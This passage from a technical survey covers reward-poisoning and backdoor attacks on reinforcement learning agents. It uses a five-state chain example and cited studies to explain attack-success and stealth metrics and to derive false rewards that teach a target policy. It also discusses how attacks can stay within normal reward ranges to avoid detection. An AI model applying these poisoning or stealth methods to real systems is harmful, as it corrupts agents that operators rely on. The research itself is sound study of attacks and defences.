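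$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}d\big(a^t,\pi^\dagger(s^t)\big)=\epsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\Delta^t|=C,\qquad \max_t|\Delta^t|=B,$$

where $\Delta^t$ is the change to the reward at step $t$. Here $\epsilon$ is the average distance from the target, and a small value is good for the attacker, whereas a large margin $\varepsilon$ is good for the attacker in the definition of epsilon-robust optimality.

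Reporting the three numbers separately avoids the arbitrary weight $\lambda$, but it often leaves two attacks unranked, because one gets closer to the target and the other interferes less. Xu and Singh rank such attacks by fixing $B$ and $C$ and comparing only $\epsilon$. They average over the whole of training because learning algorithms have no rule for which policy to keep at the end. An attack that succeeds only late in training can therefore have a poor average.

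Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, instead accept any action within a chosen radius of the target action and count the steps on which the agent's action falls outside that radius. They note that a larger radius makes the attack easier, so the count is hard to interpret without knowing the radius.

Backdoor studies usually report an attack success rate. If $\delta(s)$ is the state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ the target action and $\pi^+$ the poisoned policy, Rathbun and colleagues define the rate in their 2026 paper as

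$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi^+(a^+\mid\delta(s))\big]\ \text{ for discrete actions, and }\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathbf{1}[\lVert a^+-\pi^+(\delta(s))\rVert_\infty\le 0.2]\big]\ \text{ for continuous ones.}$$

One measure is the average probability that the agent takes the target action. Another is the share of triggered states in which every component of the action, such as the force at each joint, lies within 0.2 of the target, so an action that misses by 0.21 counts as a complete failure. Rathbun and colleagues instead define the attacker's objective as minimising the average distance from the target, because an attacker cannot induce an exact action from a continuous range.

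### One rule, several verdicts

The table shows these measures for four agents in the chain. The first learned without an attack and goes right in every state. The second has learned the target policy, "left" in state 1 and "right" elsewhere. The third goes left in every state, and the fourth chooses left or right with equal probability at every step. All returns use the true rewards, and the first three agents take no exploratory steps.

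| Measure | Right everywhere | Target policy | Left everywhere | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from state 1 | 0.385 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.48 |
| Return from state 2 | 0.539 | 0.539 | −1.0 | −0.36 |
| Takes "left" in state 1 | never | always | always | half the time |
| Agrees with the target policy, out of four states | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 on average |
| Mismatch rate from state 1 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
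| Mismatch rate from state 2 | 0% | 0% | 1% over 100 steps | 50% |

The misled agent in the second column loses 1.385 if it starts at the wall. If it starts one state to the right, in state 2, it loses nothing, because it walks to the goal and never visits the state where its rule is wrong. Its mismatch rate from state 2 is 0%, the same as the unattacked agent's. The learned rule is the same in both tests, but an evaluator who started every episode in state 2 and measured only returns and actions would conclude that the attack had no effect.

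The agent that always goes left matches the target policy in only one of the four states. Its mismatch rate is still close to zero because it soon reaches the wall and stays in the one state where the policies agree.

### Which states to average over

The verdicts differ because the measures weight states differently. Rathbun and colleagues weight every state equally in their formal definition of attack success. This suits an attacker who can show the trigger at any moment, but it counts states the agent may never reach. A mismatch rate weights each state by how often the agent visits it, and the attack itself changes where the agent goes. In the chain, a misled agent that starts at the wall spends nearly all its time there, so the average depends almost entirely on one of the four rules.

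Evaluators who average over triggered states must also choose how long the trigger stays present. *TrojanTO* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that learn from stored sequences of behaviour, tests a single triggered step in each episode. This shows whether the attacker can cause one wrong action, but crashing a vehicle may take twenty in a row. An agent that obeys the trigger 95% of the time, independently at each step, will complete all twenty only 36% of the time.

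An average success rate can also hide large differences between training runs. In a simulated task where a robot carries a ball to a table, Rathbun and colleagues found that a continuous-action version of the earlier SleeperNets attack succeeded 74.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 49.4 percentage points. Because success rates can only range from 0 to 100%, a spread this wide means that the attack worked almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others, although the average would be the same if it had worked about three-quarters of the time in every run.

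### What chance would produce

An agent that chooses actions at random takes the target action half the time when there are two actions and a tenth of the time when there are ten, so an attack success rate of 54% is barely better than chance in the first case and more than five times chance in the second. *TooBadRL* (2025), a study of how to design effective triggers, reports average success rates of 54% and 53% over nine tasks for two rival attacks. Without knowing the number of actions in each task, readers cannot tell how much of that success is due to the attacks rather than chance.

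For continuous actions, the baseline depends on the threshold and the position of the target. Suppose each component of an action ranges from −1 to 1 and the target is −1. A component chosen uniformly at random falls within 0.2 of the target 10% of the time. An action with three components therefore succeeds by chance once in a thousand tries, and one with six succeeds once in a million. A success rate of even a few per cent would be far above either baseline.

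A random baseline is much harder to beat when the measure is an average distance. With one component and a target in the middle of the range, a random agent already averages a normalised distance of 0.25, halfway between a perfect match and the worst possible miss.

An agent trained in the same way without the attack, and tested in the same triggered states, is often a better baseline than random action, because a trained agent favours some actions even without a trigger. For example, an agent that crosses a road junction accelerates many times, so "accelerate" would score well as a target action even if the backdoor had failed. Xu and Singh include an unattacked learner when they plot distances from the target. In their main comparisons, Rathbun and colleagues report the unattacked agent's return but not how often it takes the target action.

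### Why lost return is not enough

Rangi and colleagues express lost return as regret over $T$ episodes,

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^{\pi^*}(s_t)-V^{\pi_t}(s_t)\big),$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the true value of following $\pi$ from the starting state $s$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_t$ is the policy the agent uses in episode $t$. A successful attack leaves the learner with little regret under the poisoned rewards and a great deal under the true ones.

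Regret is the natural measure for a non-targeted attack, but it is ambiguous for a targeted one. From state 1, the agent that learned the target policy and the agent that goes left everywhere both earn −1.0, so their regret is identical. A programming error that swapped the two actions would also produce the same regret. Even a return below the −0.48 earned by tossing a coin shows only that the agent consistently does something harmful, not that an attacker chose its behaviour.

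Some successful attacks lower the return only slightly. Xu and Singh include target policies that perform as well as the best policy a learner could find. They reason that an attacker may care about one feature of the behaviour, and that a high score makes the attack harder to notice. Such attacks would barely increase regret. To show that an attack taught a particular rule, an experiment has to compare the agent's actions in the target states with those of an otherwise identical agent trained without interference.

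### Stealth

Researchers use "stealth" for two separate properties. One concerns the training data: the attacker should change little. Rakhsha and colleagues measure the change to the environment as

$$\Big(\sum_{s,a}\big(C_r\,|\hat R(s,a)-\bar R(s,a)|+C_p\sum_{s'}|\hat P(s,a,s')-\bar P(s,a,s')|\big)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The bars mark the original rewards and transition probabilities, the hats mark the poisoned ones, and the weights $C_r$ and $C_p$ set how much each kind of change counts. With $p=1$ the formula adds up all the changes, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest single change. They call this an attack cost too, but it measures only the attacker's effort. For an agent that is still learning, they apply the same formula to the changes made at each step instead of to changes in the table of rewards.

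The two versions can give very different numbers for the same attack. Raising the reward for bumping into the wall from −0.1 to 0.05 changes one entry of the reward function by 0.15. But if the attacker has to falsify each reward as it arrives, and the agent bumps into the wall a thousand times, the changes add up to 150. Neither number measures whether anyone would notice the attack, which depends on what the victim checks.

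The other property concerns the finished agent, which should perform normally when no trigger is present. Rathbun and colleagues write this as the average difference in true value between the poisoned policy $\pi^+$ and a policy $\pi$ from training without an attack:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,|V_{\pi^+}(s)-V_{\pi}(s)|\,\big].$$

The result also depends on which states are measured. The misled agent's difference is 0.346 when averaged over all four states of the chain, but zero when measured only from state 2. The definition uses all states, while the experiments measure the return from the start of an episode. The definition also penalises a poisoned agent that does better than a normal one, as happened in several experiments. In the video game Frogger, for example, agents with the backdoor averaged 480 points and normal agents 380. Rathbun and colleagues treat the higher score as a strength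 of the attack.

*TrojanTO* divides the poisoned agent's return by the normal agent's, so that 1 means no loss. This works when returns are positive. In the chain, however, dividing the misled agent's return of −1.0 by the normal agent's 0.385 gives −2.6, which has no clear meaning. A scale that puts the random agent at 0 and the normal agent at 1 avoids the problem. Returns also fluctuate a lot during training, so the attacker in *UNIDOOR* (2025) checks the success rate at every step but has to smooth the return over several episodes before relying on it.

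### Reporting success and stealth together

Attack success and stealth are each trivial to achieve alone but difficult to achieve together. An agent that always takes the target action has an attack success rate of 100% but is useless at its task, while an attacker who does nothing has perfect stealth.

Rathbun and colleagues compared their attack with the adapted version of SleeperNets in the simulated version of the junction task. SleeperNets had a higher success rate (99.8% against 92.3%), but it reduced the agent's normal return from 238 to 159, while their own attack reduced it only to 227. They conclude that the drop to 159 makes SleeperNets easy to detect. However, returns under SleeperNets had a standard deviation of 138, so this is probably true of only some of the trained agents.

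Evaluating a defence also requires both the attack success rate and the agent's normal performance. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how backdoors interact with techniques that keep a neural network able to learn over long periods. One of these, weight clipping, keeps the network's parameters within a fixed range. When an attacker added the backdoor to an already trained agent, weight clipping lowered the attack success rate by an average of 17%, but it also lowered normal performance by 20%. Much of the apparent protection may therefore be damage to everything the agent had learned, including its task.

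*TrojanTO* and *TooBadRL* each combine attack success and normal performance into a single score. This makes attacks easy to rank but hides the trade-off between the two measures. For instance, a plain average would give 0.75 both to an attack that scores 0.75 on each measure and to one that always succeeds but halves the agent's normal return. The second would be useless to an attacker who needs the victim to deploy the agent.

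### How far the effect was shown to reach

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that use a learned model to predict the consequences of their actions. They recommend that researchers report an attack's success at the deepest causal level where they have demonstrated an effect: the agent's internal model, its predictions, its plan, its action, a real safety consequence, or behaviour that persists after later updates. An effect at one level does not establish an effect at the next.

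A simple Q-learner has no separate predictions or plans, but the rest of the list still applies. In the chain, a higher Q-value for "left" than for "right" in state 1 is an internal change. Moving left at the wall is a change of action, and earning −1.0 instead of 0.385 is the consequence. Persistence is a separate matter of whether the rule survives once the rewards are true again. An evaluator who reads the Q-table but starts every episode in state 2 has shown only the internal change. That is weaker evidence than seeing the agent walk into the wall, but it is more than the evaluator would find from the return alone, which stays at 0.539.

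By this standard, a proof that the target policy is epsilon-robust optimal shows only that the environment has changed, unless a second theorem covers the learner. The counts by Zhang and colleagues show a change inside the agent, and a mismatch rate or an attack success rate shows a change in its actions. *PNAct* (2025) also tests for a consequence. It studies agents that must keep some measure of danger under a limit, and its test for an effective backdoor includes whether the agent breaks that limit when the trigger appears. The test gives only a yes or a no, so it treats a slight breach and a disastrous one alike.

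Evidence for a deeper effect can be thin. When Rathbun and colleagues triggered the backdoor in a real robot, they showed a physical consequence as well as a changed action, but the speeds they plot come from two runs. The 92.3% success rate in simulation is based on five training runs and a hundred test episodes, but it measures only whether the agent chose the target action.

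## How do false rewards make a wrong action look best?

An agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. An attacker who controls the rewards can therefore make the agent choose a wrong action by raising that action's Q-value or lowering the Q-value of the right one. The two methods differ in how large the false rewards must be and how long the attacker must supply them.

### Editing a stored record

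The batch learner that Ma and colleagues attacked is the simplest case, because it reads a fixed record once and then plans. It averages the recorded rewards for each pair of state and action to get a reward table $R$, and estimates the transition probabilities $P$ from the recorded moves. Editing the rewards changes $R$ but not $P$. The attacker looks for the smallest edit that satisfies two conditions, the second for every action $a$ other than the target action:

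$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s')),\qquad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon.$$

The first condition is the Bellman equation with the target action's value in place of the usual maximum over actions. Ma and colleagues could make this substitution because the second condition already makes the target action the best one in every state. The maximum would make the equation non-linear and the search difficult. Without it, both conditions are linear and the problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best edit without getting stuck on a poorer one.

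A solution always exists, whatever the target policy. Each table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $V(s')$ is the highest Q-value in the next state.

The attacker can write down any Q-values that favour the target policy and read off the rewards that produce them.

Suppose the record of the five-state chain contains each of the eight pairs of state and action once. An agent that always chooses "left" at the wall bumps into it at every step, and its total discounted reward is ten times the reward for one bump. Going right from the wall is worth 0.385, so the two actions are equally good when the reward for a bump is raised by 0.139, from −0.1 to 0.0385. Any larger increase makes "left" the better action.

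The increase equals the action gap in state 1, which is what the agent loses by bumping once before it leaves. If a false reward makes up for that loss, the agent loses nothing by bumping any number of times before it leaves.

Changing this one reward is the best edit for keeping the total change small. An attacker who wants to keep the largest single change small would instead spread the edit over five rewards. Adding 0.103 to the reward for bumping and subtracting 0.103 from each of the four rewards on the way to the goal also makes the two actions equally good. Ma and colleagues proved that the largest single change in the best such edit lies between $\tfrac12(1-\gamma)$ and $\tfrac12(1+\gamma)$ times the target policy's worst shortfall in Q-value, including the margin. For the chain, this range is 0.007 to 0.132.

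The attacker has to change the rewards by a larger total when the same event is recorded many times. If the record contains a hundred bumps, the attacker has to raise their average reward by 0.139, either by adding 0.139 to each or by adding the full 13.9 to one. The second option would produce a reward of 13.8, which would be easy to spot in a task whose rewards otherwise never exceed 0.9.

The size of an edit to the rewards doesn't predict whether it will change the policy. In one example from Ma and colleagues, an agent in either of two states can stay, for a reward of 1, or move to the other state, for a reward of 0. Counting discounted future rewards, staying is worth 10 and moving 9. The attacker swaps the rewards, so that moving earns a reward of 1 and staying earns 0, and the agent learns to move. Ma and colleagues also applied reward shaping to the same data, which lowered all four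 rewards by 1. Each reward changed by as much as in the attack, but the agent still learned to stay, and learned it faster.

In larger tasks, the attacker's edits were much smaller than the original rewards, with both measured as the square root of the sum of squares. In one grid maze, the attacker redirected the agent along a different path with an edit of 2.64 to rewards of 21.61, and in another with an edit of 0.38 to rewards of 11.09. In a simulated vehicle task, the attacker changed where the vehicle came to rest by altering 400 recorded rewards. That edit measured 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards.

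The vehicle's controller was a linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that computes the driving force as a linear function of position and speed. The attacker can only target a policy that the regulator would compute for some loss function of the form it assumes, so Ma and colleagues picked a loss function first and derived the target policy from it.

### Penalising a live learner

An attacker who used the same edit on an agent that learns as it acts would have to keep adding false rewards. Once the agent has learned to stay at the wall, it bumps into it at every step, and the attacker has to add another 0.139 each time. Over a million steps at the wall, the false rewards add up to about 139,000.

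Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, avoid this by leaving the rewards for target actions alone and penalising the others. They derived the smallest penalties that work. For a non-target action $a$ in state $s$, let $\pi'$ be the policy that takes $a$ in $s$ and otherwise follows the target policy. The false reward is

$$\hat R(s,a)=\bar R(s,a)-\left[\frac{\bar\rho(\pi')-\bar\rho(\pi^\dagger)+\varepsilon}{\bar\mu(s)}\right]^+,$$

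where $\bar\rho$ is a policy's score under the true rewards, $\bar\mu(s)$ is the share of its time that $\pi'$ spends in $s$, and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The numerator is the advantage the attacker has to cancel, plus the margin. The attacker divides by $\bar\mu(s)$ because $\pi'$ incurs the penalty only when it visits $s$. If it spends a tenth of its time there, the penalty per visit has to be ten times the average advantage.

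The 2020 paper scores policies by average reward per step, but Rakhsha and colleagues extended the method to discounted rewards. With discounted rewards, the fraction equals the Q-value of $a$ minus the value of the target action, plus a term for the margin. Both values are calculated assuming the agent follows the target policy afterwards.

In state 1 of the chain, "right" is worth 0.385 and bumping into the wall forever is worth −1. The penalty for "right" is therefore 1.385 plus a small margin, so the agent receives about −1.485 instead of −0.1. No other reward has to change. In state 2, for example, "left" is already much worse than "right" because it leads to the wall, where the agent then bumps forever.

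The penalty is as large as the loss the misleading rule causes. The attacker doesn't make bumping into the wall more attractive, so leaving the wall has to look even worse than staying there forever.

#### Why the learner makes the attack cheap

A penalty of 1.385 is ten times the payment of 0.139, but the attacker needs it only when the agent goes right at the wall. A no-regret learner does so less and less often, because each departure lowers its score under the false rewards, and the attacker's spending falls with it:

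$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total change}]\ \le\ (\text{largest penalty})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{number of off-target steps}].$$

Suppose the learner departs from the target policy 100 times in its first 10,000 steps, and the number of departures grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps, it has departed 1,000 times and the attacker has changed the rewards by a total of 1,385, about a hundredth of the 139,000 needed to cover every bump.

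Rakhsha and colleagues tested this on a small environment with four states and a no-regret algorithm called UCRL. When the attacker only penalised non-target actions, the learner's mismatch rate and the average change per step both kept falling. When the attacker could also alter rewards for target actions, the false reward table was closer to the true one, but the total change grew in proportion to the number of steps. The attack that changes a stored reward table least can therefore require large total changes when used on a live learner.

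Penalties have a smaller advantage if the agent never stops exploring. In the extended study, Rakhsha and colleagues attacked a Q-learner that explored at a fixed rate of 0.001, and both measures levelled off instead of falling towards zero. In the chain, a misled Q-learner with an exploration rate of 0.1 goes right on 5% of its steps at the wall. Penalising those steps changes the reward at the wall by an average of 0.069 per step, while rewarding the other 95% would change it by 0.132. Penalties still require less change, but only by about half, and the attacker has to keep applying them.

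### Working under a cap

An attacker who may change each reward by at most 0.2 can't impose a penalty of 1.385. Zhang and colleagues describe a method for this case that makes the target action look better and the alternatives look worse. The method is non-adaptive, meaning the false reward depends only on the current step, not on what the agent has learned.

The attacker starts from the true Q-values. In each target state, they raise the values of the target actions by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the most that any reward may change, and lower the values of the other actions by the same amount. They then calculate the rewards that would produce these new Q-values. Each reward depends on one Q-value and on $\gamma$ times the values that follow it, so these changes move no reward by more than $\Delta$.

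Take a cap of 0.2 on the chain, with state 1 as the only target state. The Q-values there move by $0.2/1.9=0.105$:

- "Left" rises from 0.247 to 0.352.
- "Right" falls from 0.385 to 0.280.

These values determine the rewards. An agent that bumps into the wall stays in state 1, which is now worth 0.352, so the reward for bumping has to be $0.352-0.9\times0.352=0.035$, an increase of 0.135. Going right leads to state 2, which is still worth 0.539, so its reward becomes $0.280-0.9\times0.539=-0.205$, a decrease of 0.105.

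One reward outside the target state changes too. Going left from state 2 leads to state 1, whose value has dropped from 0.385 to 0.352. To keep the Q-value of that move at 0.247, the attacker has to add 0.030 to its reward. The attack would work without this correction, since "left" in state 2 would be worth 0.217, compared with 0.539 for "right". The construction includes the correction to keep every Q-value outside the target states unchanged.

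The table compares the reward changes on the chain, without margins. The last row shows how much the attacker changes the reward for each step that a fully misled agent spends at the wall, if the attacker makes the changes while the agent is learning.

| State and action | True reward | Smallest total change | Smallest single change | Penalties only | Cap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | −0.1 | +0.139 | +0.103 | 0 | +0.135 |
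| 1, right | −0.1 | 0 | −0.103 | −1.385 | −0.105 |
| 2, left | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.030 |
| 2, right | −0.1 | 0 | −0.103 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, right | −0.1 | 0 | −0.103 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, right | 0.9 | 0 | −0.103 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per step at the wall | | 0.139 | 0.103 | 0 | 0.135 |

The capped construction is therefore costly to maintain, although Zhang and colleagues' measure of attack cost doesn't include this expense.

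The choice of target states also affects how much the rewards change. If all four states are targets, as in Zhang and colleagues' description of the chain, the construction alters all eight rewards, three of them by the full 0.2, even though only the rule for state 1 has to change.

#### Waiting for the agent to reach the wall

With a cap of 0.2, the agent's table differed from the target policy in an average of 9,430 of 100,000 rounds. The false rewards at the wall have no effect until the agent reaches the wall, and an agent that has learned to move right rarely reaches it.

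In the proof by Zhang and colleagues, every episode starts next to the goal. An agent that goes right except when exploring, with an exploration rate of 0.1, steps left only 5% of the time. To reach the wall from the start, it must step left three more times than right within one episode, which happens after about 8,000 steps on average. That is close to the 9,430 rounds Zhang and colleagues measured. Each extra state in the chain multiplies the average wait by roughly 19, so one more would raise it to about 153,000 steps.

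The waiting time therefore grows exponentially with the length of the chain. For general environments, Zhang and colleagues proved only an upper limit on how long their non-adaptive attack takes, a limit that can be exponential in the number of states. Non-adaptive attacks aren't necessarily slow. If episodes on the chain started equally often in each of the four states, a quarter of them would start at the wall and the long wait would disappear.

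### Reading the learner's values

An adaptive attacker reads the agent's Q-table at every step and uses it to choose the false reward. The attacker can therefore calculate exactly how large a change will give the wrong action the highest Q-value, and can lead the agent to the states that matter to the attack.

Suppose the agent has learned the true values and goes right at the wall. To reverse this rule, the attacker wants to lower the entry for "right" from 0.385 to just below the 0.247 for "left". With a learning rate of 0.9, the entry moves by 0.9 times any change in the reward, so subtracting slightly more than 0.154 from a single reward is enough.

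The rule isn't secure yet, because the true reward of −0.1 at the next bump would lower the entry for "left" to 0.134 and make "right" the better action again. The attacker has to add about 0.125 to keep "left" ahead, and do the same at later bumps.

#### Farthest state first

Zhang and colleagues designed the Fast Adaptive Attack to teach an agent target actions in several states. The attacker works through these target states in order of their distance from the start, farthest first. For each one, it uses false rewards to teach the agent whatever actions lead there. Once the agent has learned the target action in that state, the attacker moves on to the next state without changing what the agent learned in the previous one.

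On the chain, when episodes start next to the goal, the attacker first teaches the agent to go left in states 4, 3 and 2. The attacker eventually wants the agent to go right in these states, but going left brings it to the wall, where the attacker teaches it to go left. In later episodes, the attacker still uses "left" in states 4 and 3 to bring the agent to state 2, where it now teaches "right". It then teaches "right" in state 3, and finally in state 4.

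This order keeps the attacker from cutting off the agent's route to the wall. If the attacker taught "right" in state 2 first, the agent would turn back there and reach the wall only through exploratory steps.

#### What adaptation saves

With a cap of 1, the Fast Adaptive Attack left an average of 30.4 rounds of disagreement out of 100,000. Zhang and colleagues then used a reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3, to train an attacker that adds its own correction to each false reward from the Fast Adaptive Attack. This reduced the rounds of disagreement to 13. On a ten-by-ten grid, where the Fast Adaptive Attack took an inefficient route through the target states, the same refinement cut the steps needed from about 1,000 to about 500.

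These attacks had a cap five times as large as that of the non-adaptive attack that took 9,430 rounds, so adaptation alone doesn't explain the difference. With a cap of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. But a larger cap had little effect on the best non-adaptive attacks that Zhang and colleagues found, so adaptation probably explains most of the difference at a cap of 1.

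Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving every attack the same cap of 2 and varying the chain from 3 to 12 states. The number of training steps the best non-adaptive attack needed grew exponentially with the number of states, while the number the adaptive attacks needed grew linearly.

The theorem for the Fast Adaptive Attack is weaker than this result. It limits the total number of rounds of disagreement to

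$$\frac{k\,|S|\,|A|\,H}{1-q}+\frac{|A|}{1-q}\left(\frac{|A|}{q}\right)^{k}D,$$

where $k$ is the number of target states, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the length of the longest episode and $q$ is the exploration rate. $D$ is the longest average travel time between any two states when the agent takes the best route apart from exploratory steps.

The number of target states appears as an exponent. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20. Zhang and colleagues therefore guarantee polynomial growth only under several conditions:

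- The number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states.
- Travel times and episode lengths grow at most polynomially with the number of states, as in grid worlds with suitably short episodes.
- The cap is large enough that it never limits a false reward.

A chain made up entirely of target states violates the first condition. For the chain with four target states, the second term alone is more than 350,000, while the measured cost is 30.4. Zhang and colleagues accept that their limit could probably be improved. Until then, the evidence that adaptive attacks are fast with many target states comes from experiments.

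### From tables to neural networks

The learner's values are much harder to read when the learner is a neural network, because they aren't stored in a short table. Zhang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on a deep Q-network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They froze every layer except the last so that the attacker had fewer numbers to track. The attack ruined the agent's performance faster than a constant false reward did, but they didn't design it to teach a particular policy.

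Xu and Singh took the opposite approach and ignored the learner's internal state. At each step, their attacker compares the agent's action $a$ with the target action and changes the reward by

$$-\Delta\cdot d\big(a,\pi^\dagger(s)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the actions are discrete, every wrong action incurs the same penalty $\Delta$. If they are continuous, the penalty grows with the distance from the target. Xu and Singh call this the "adaptive target attack", but it is non-adaptive in the sense Zhang and colleagues use, because the false reward doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

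An earlier untargeted attack used the same rule. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh generated a policy at random and penalised every action that departed from it, so that the agent would learn to behave badly. They also proposed penalising the actions of a competent policy, which makes good behaviour look bad without specifying what should replace it.

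Xu and Singh's method resembles the penalties of Rakhsha and colleagues, but uses the same size of penalty, $\Delta$, for every state. The attacker doesn't know the environment and can't calculate how large each penalty needs to be, so $\Delta$ is a guess. On the chain, it would have to exceed 1.385. Otherwise, the agent would still learn to go right at the wall, and the attacker would have to apply the penalty at each correct step. Similarly, in Xu and Singh's experiments, a very small $\Delta$ sometimes left the agent's actions about as far from the target as they were without an attack.

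#### Replacing a theorem with an assumption

Deep networks are not guaranteed in general to learn the best policy, so Xu and Singh assume that the learner is efficient, meaning that with high probability its actions are close to the best ones for most of its training. If this holds in the poisoned environment, the agent stays close to the target policy and the attacker has little to penalise. Rakhsha and colleagues make the same argument for a no-regret learner, but they could rely on a proven property of the algorithm instead of an assumption.

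They also proved that, among all false rewards that change the true reward by no more than $\Delta\cdot d$, theirs gives the target policy the largest lead over competing policies. Whether that lead is positive depends on $\Delta$.

#### What the experiments found

The main experiments used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Xu and Singh trained the MountainCar agents for 240,000 steps and the HalfCheetah agents for 600,000, and repeated each experiment ten times. For each task, they used a random, a medium-skill and an expert target policy. They also tested four other tasks, each with a different learning algorithm, and measured the following average distances from the target policy, without the attack and with it.

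| Task | $\Delta$ | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CartPole | 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper | 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d | 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack brought the agent closer to the target in all twelve cases, but not equally close. In Acrobot, which has discrete actions, the agent took the random policy's action on 98% of steps. In CartPole, it still differed from the expert target on about a quarter of steps. In Walker2d, where actions are continuous, the agent was still 0.30 away from the expert target, too far to say it had learned that policy. These averages cover all of training, so the final policies may have been closer.

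In every task, the agent came closest to the target policy when that policy was randomly generated. Perhaps random policies are easier to imitate, for instance because they take nearly the same action in many states, but Xu and Singh don't test this.

#### Cheaper than the alternatives

Xu and Singh compared their attack with two simpler ones. One adds $\Delta$ to the reward for the target action and subtracts $\Delta$ for any other. It brought the agent about as close to the target as their attack did, but it changes the reward at every step, so the total change is $\Delta$ times the number of training steps. When both attacks had the same limit on total change, the simpler one reached it early, and the true rewards then contradicted what the agent had learned.

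The other alternative applies the same penalty to every action outside a chosen radius around a continuous target, and none to actions inside it. It did worse at every radius tested. When an agent's action is far from the target, moving slightly closer or further away doesn't change the penalty, so the agent can't learn which way to adjust, as it could if the penalty grew with distance.

Xu and Singh also compared their attack with that of Sun and colleagues, which lets the attacker copy the learner's policy. On a simulated swimming robot, the two were about equally effective, but Xu and Singh's simpler penalty took about a fiftieth of the computing time. The target was a policy that always takes the same action, and Xu and Singh had to adapt their attack to the other attack's limits, so the comparison covers only an easy case.

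#### How small the false rewards are

Xu and Singh describe the budgets as very limited. The penalties add up to little when the agent seldom departs from the target, but each one is large compared with the rewards in these tasks. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, and the penalty there was 5. In HalfCheetah, the expert policy received 12,766 per episode, or about 13 per step over the standard 1,000 steps, while the tests with a limited budget allowed penalties of up to 50. A victim who checked for rewards outside the usual range could notice many of these changes. The backdoor attack of Kiourti and colleagues would pass the same check because it keeps false rewards within the normal range.

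If the agent keeps exploring at a constant rate, an attacker using a fixed penalty has to penalise a constant share of the agent's steps for as long as the attack continues. The attack therefore also can't meet the later standard of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, which requires the total change to grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

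## When is it impossible to teach the wrong rule?

False rewards cannot teach the target policy if they differ too little from the true rewards. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, calculated this limit for an agent that uses Q-learning. Their agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, which only reverses the signs. Their attacker always reports the same false reward for the same state and action.

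### The robust region

Under these conditions the agent's Q-table still converges, but to different values. If the attacker changes no reward by more than $\Delta$, no Q-value differs from its true value by more than $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, because a change of $\Delta$ at every step adds up to $\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta+\dots=\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the attacker can move a Q-value by at most $10\Delta$.

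To succeed, the attacker must move the table into the set of tables that produce the target policy. Let $D$ be the distance from the true table $Q^*$ to that set, measured by the largest change in any entry. The attacker must change at least one reward by $(1-\gamma)D$ or more. Huang and Zhu call the ball of this radius around the true rewards the robust region. An agent whose rewards stay inside this region never learns the target policy.

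In state 1 of the chain, "left" is worth 0.247 and "right" is worth 0.385. The nearest table that favours "left" raises the value of "left" by 0.069 and lowers the value of "right" by the same amount, so $D=0.069$ and the radius of the robust region is 0.0069.

The agent is safe only if its true values are far from the point where the best action changes. A large difference between the target policy and the correct one does not protect it, because two almost identical value tables can lead to opposite actions in every state.

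Leaving the robust region isn't enough for the attacker, because the false rewards must also push in the right direction. Adding 0.5 to the reward for reaching the goal takes the chain well outside the region but makes "right" look even better. Huang and Zhu give the exact condition for success, which in terms of rewards is

$$\tilde r(s,a)\;<\;\tilde V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde V(s')\big]\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every non-target action } a.$$

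Here $\tilde V$ is the value of following the target policy under the false rewards $\tilde r$. The right-hand side is the reward at which action $a$ would be exactly as good as the target action.

#### When only some rewards are within reach

An attacker who can falsify rewards in only some states may fail however large the false rewards are. Suppose the attacker of the chain controls only the rewards in state 4, next to the goal, and lowers the reward for entering the goal to some number $x$. Bumping into the wall forever is worth −1, so the agent prefers the wall in state 1 only if going right is worth less than −1, which requires $x<-1$. But under the target policy the agent must also go right in state 2, and it prefers to do so only if $x>-1$. No value of $x$ satisfies both conditions, because a goal bad enough to keep the agent at the wall also makes it turn back in state 2.

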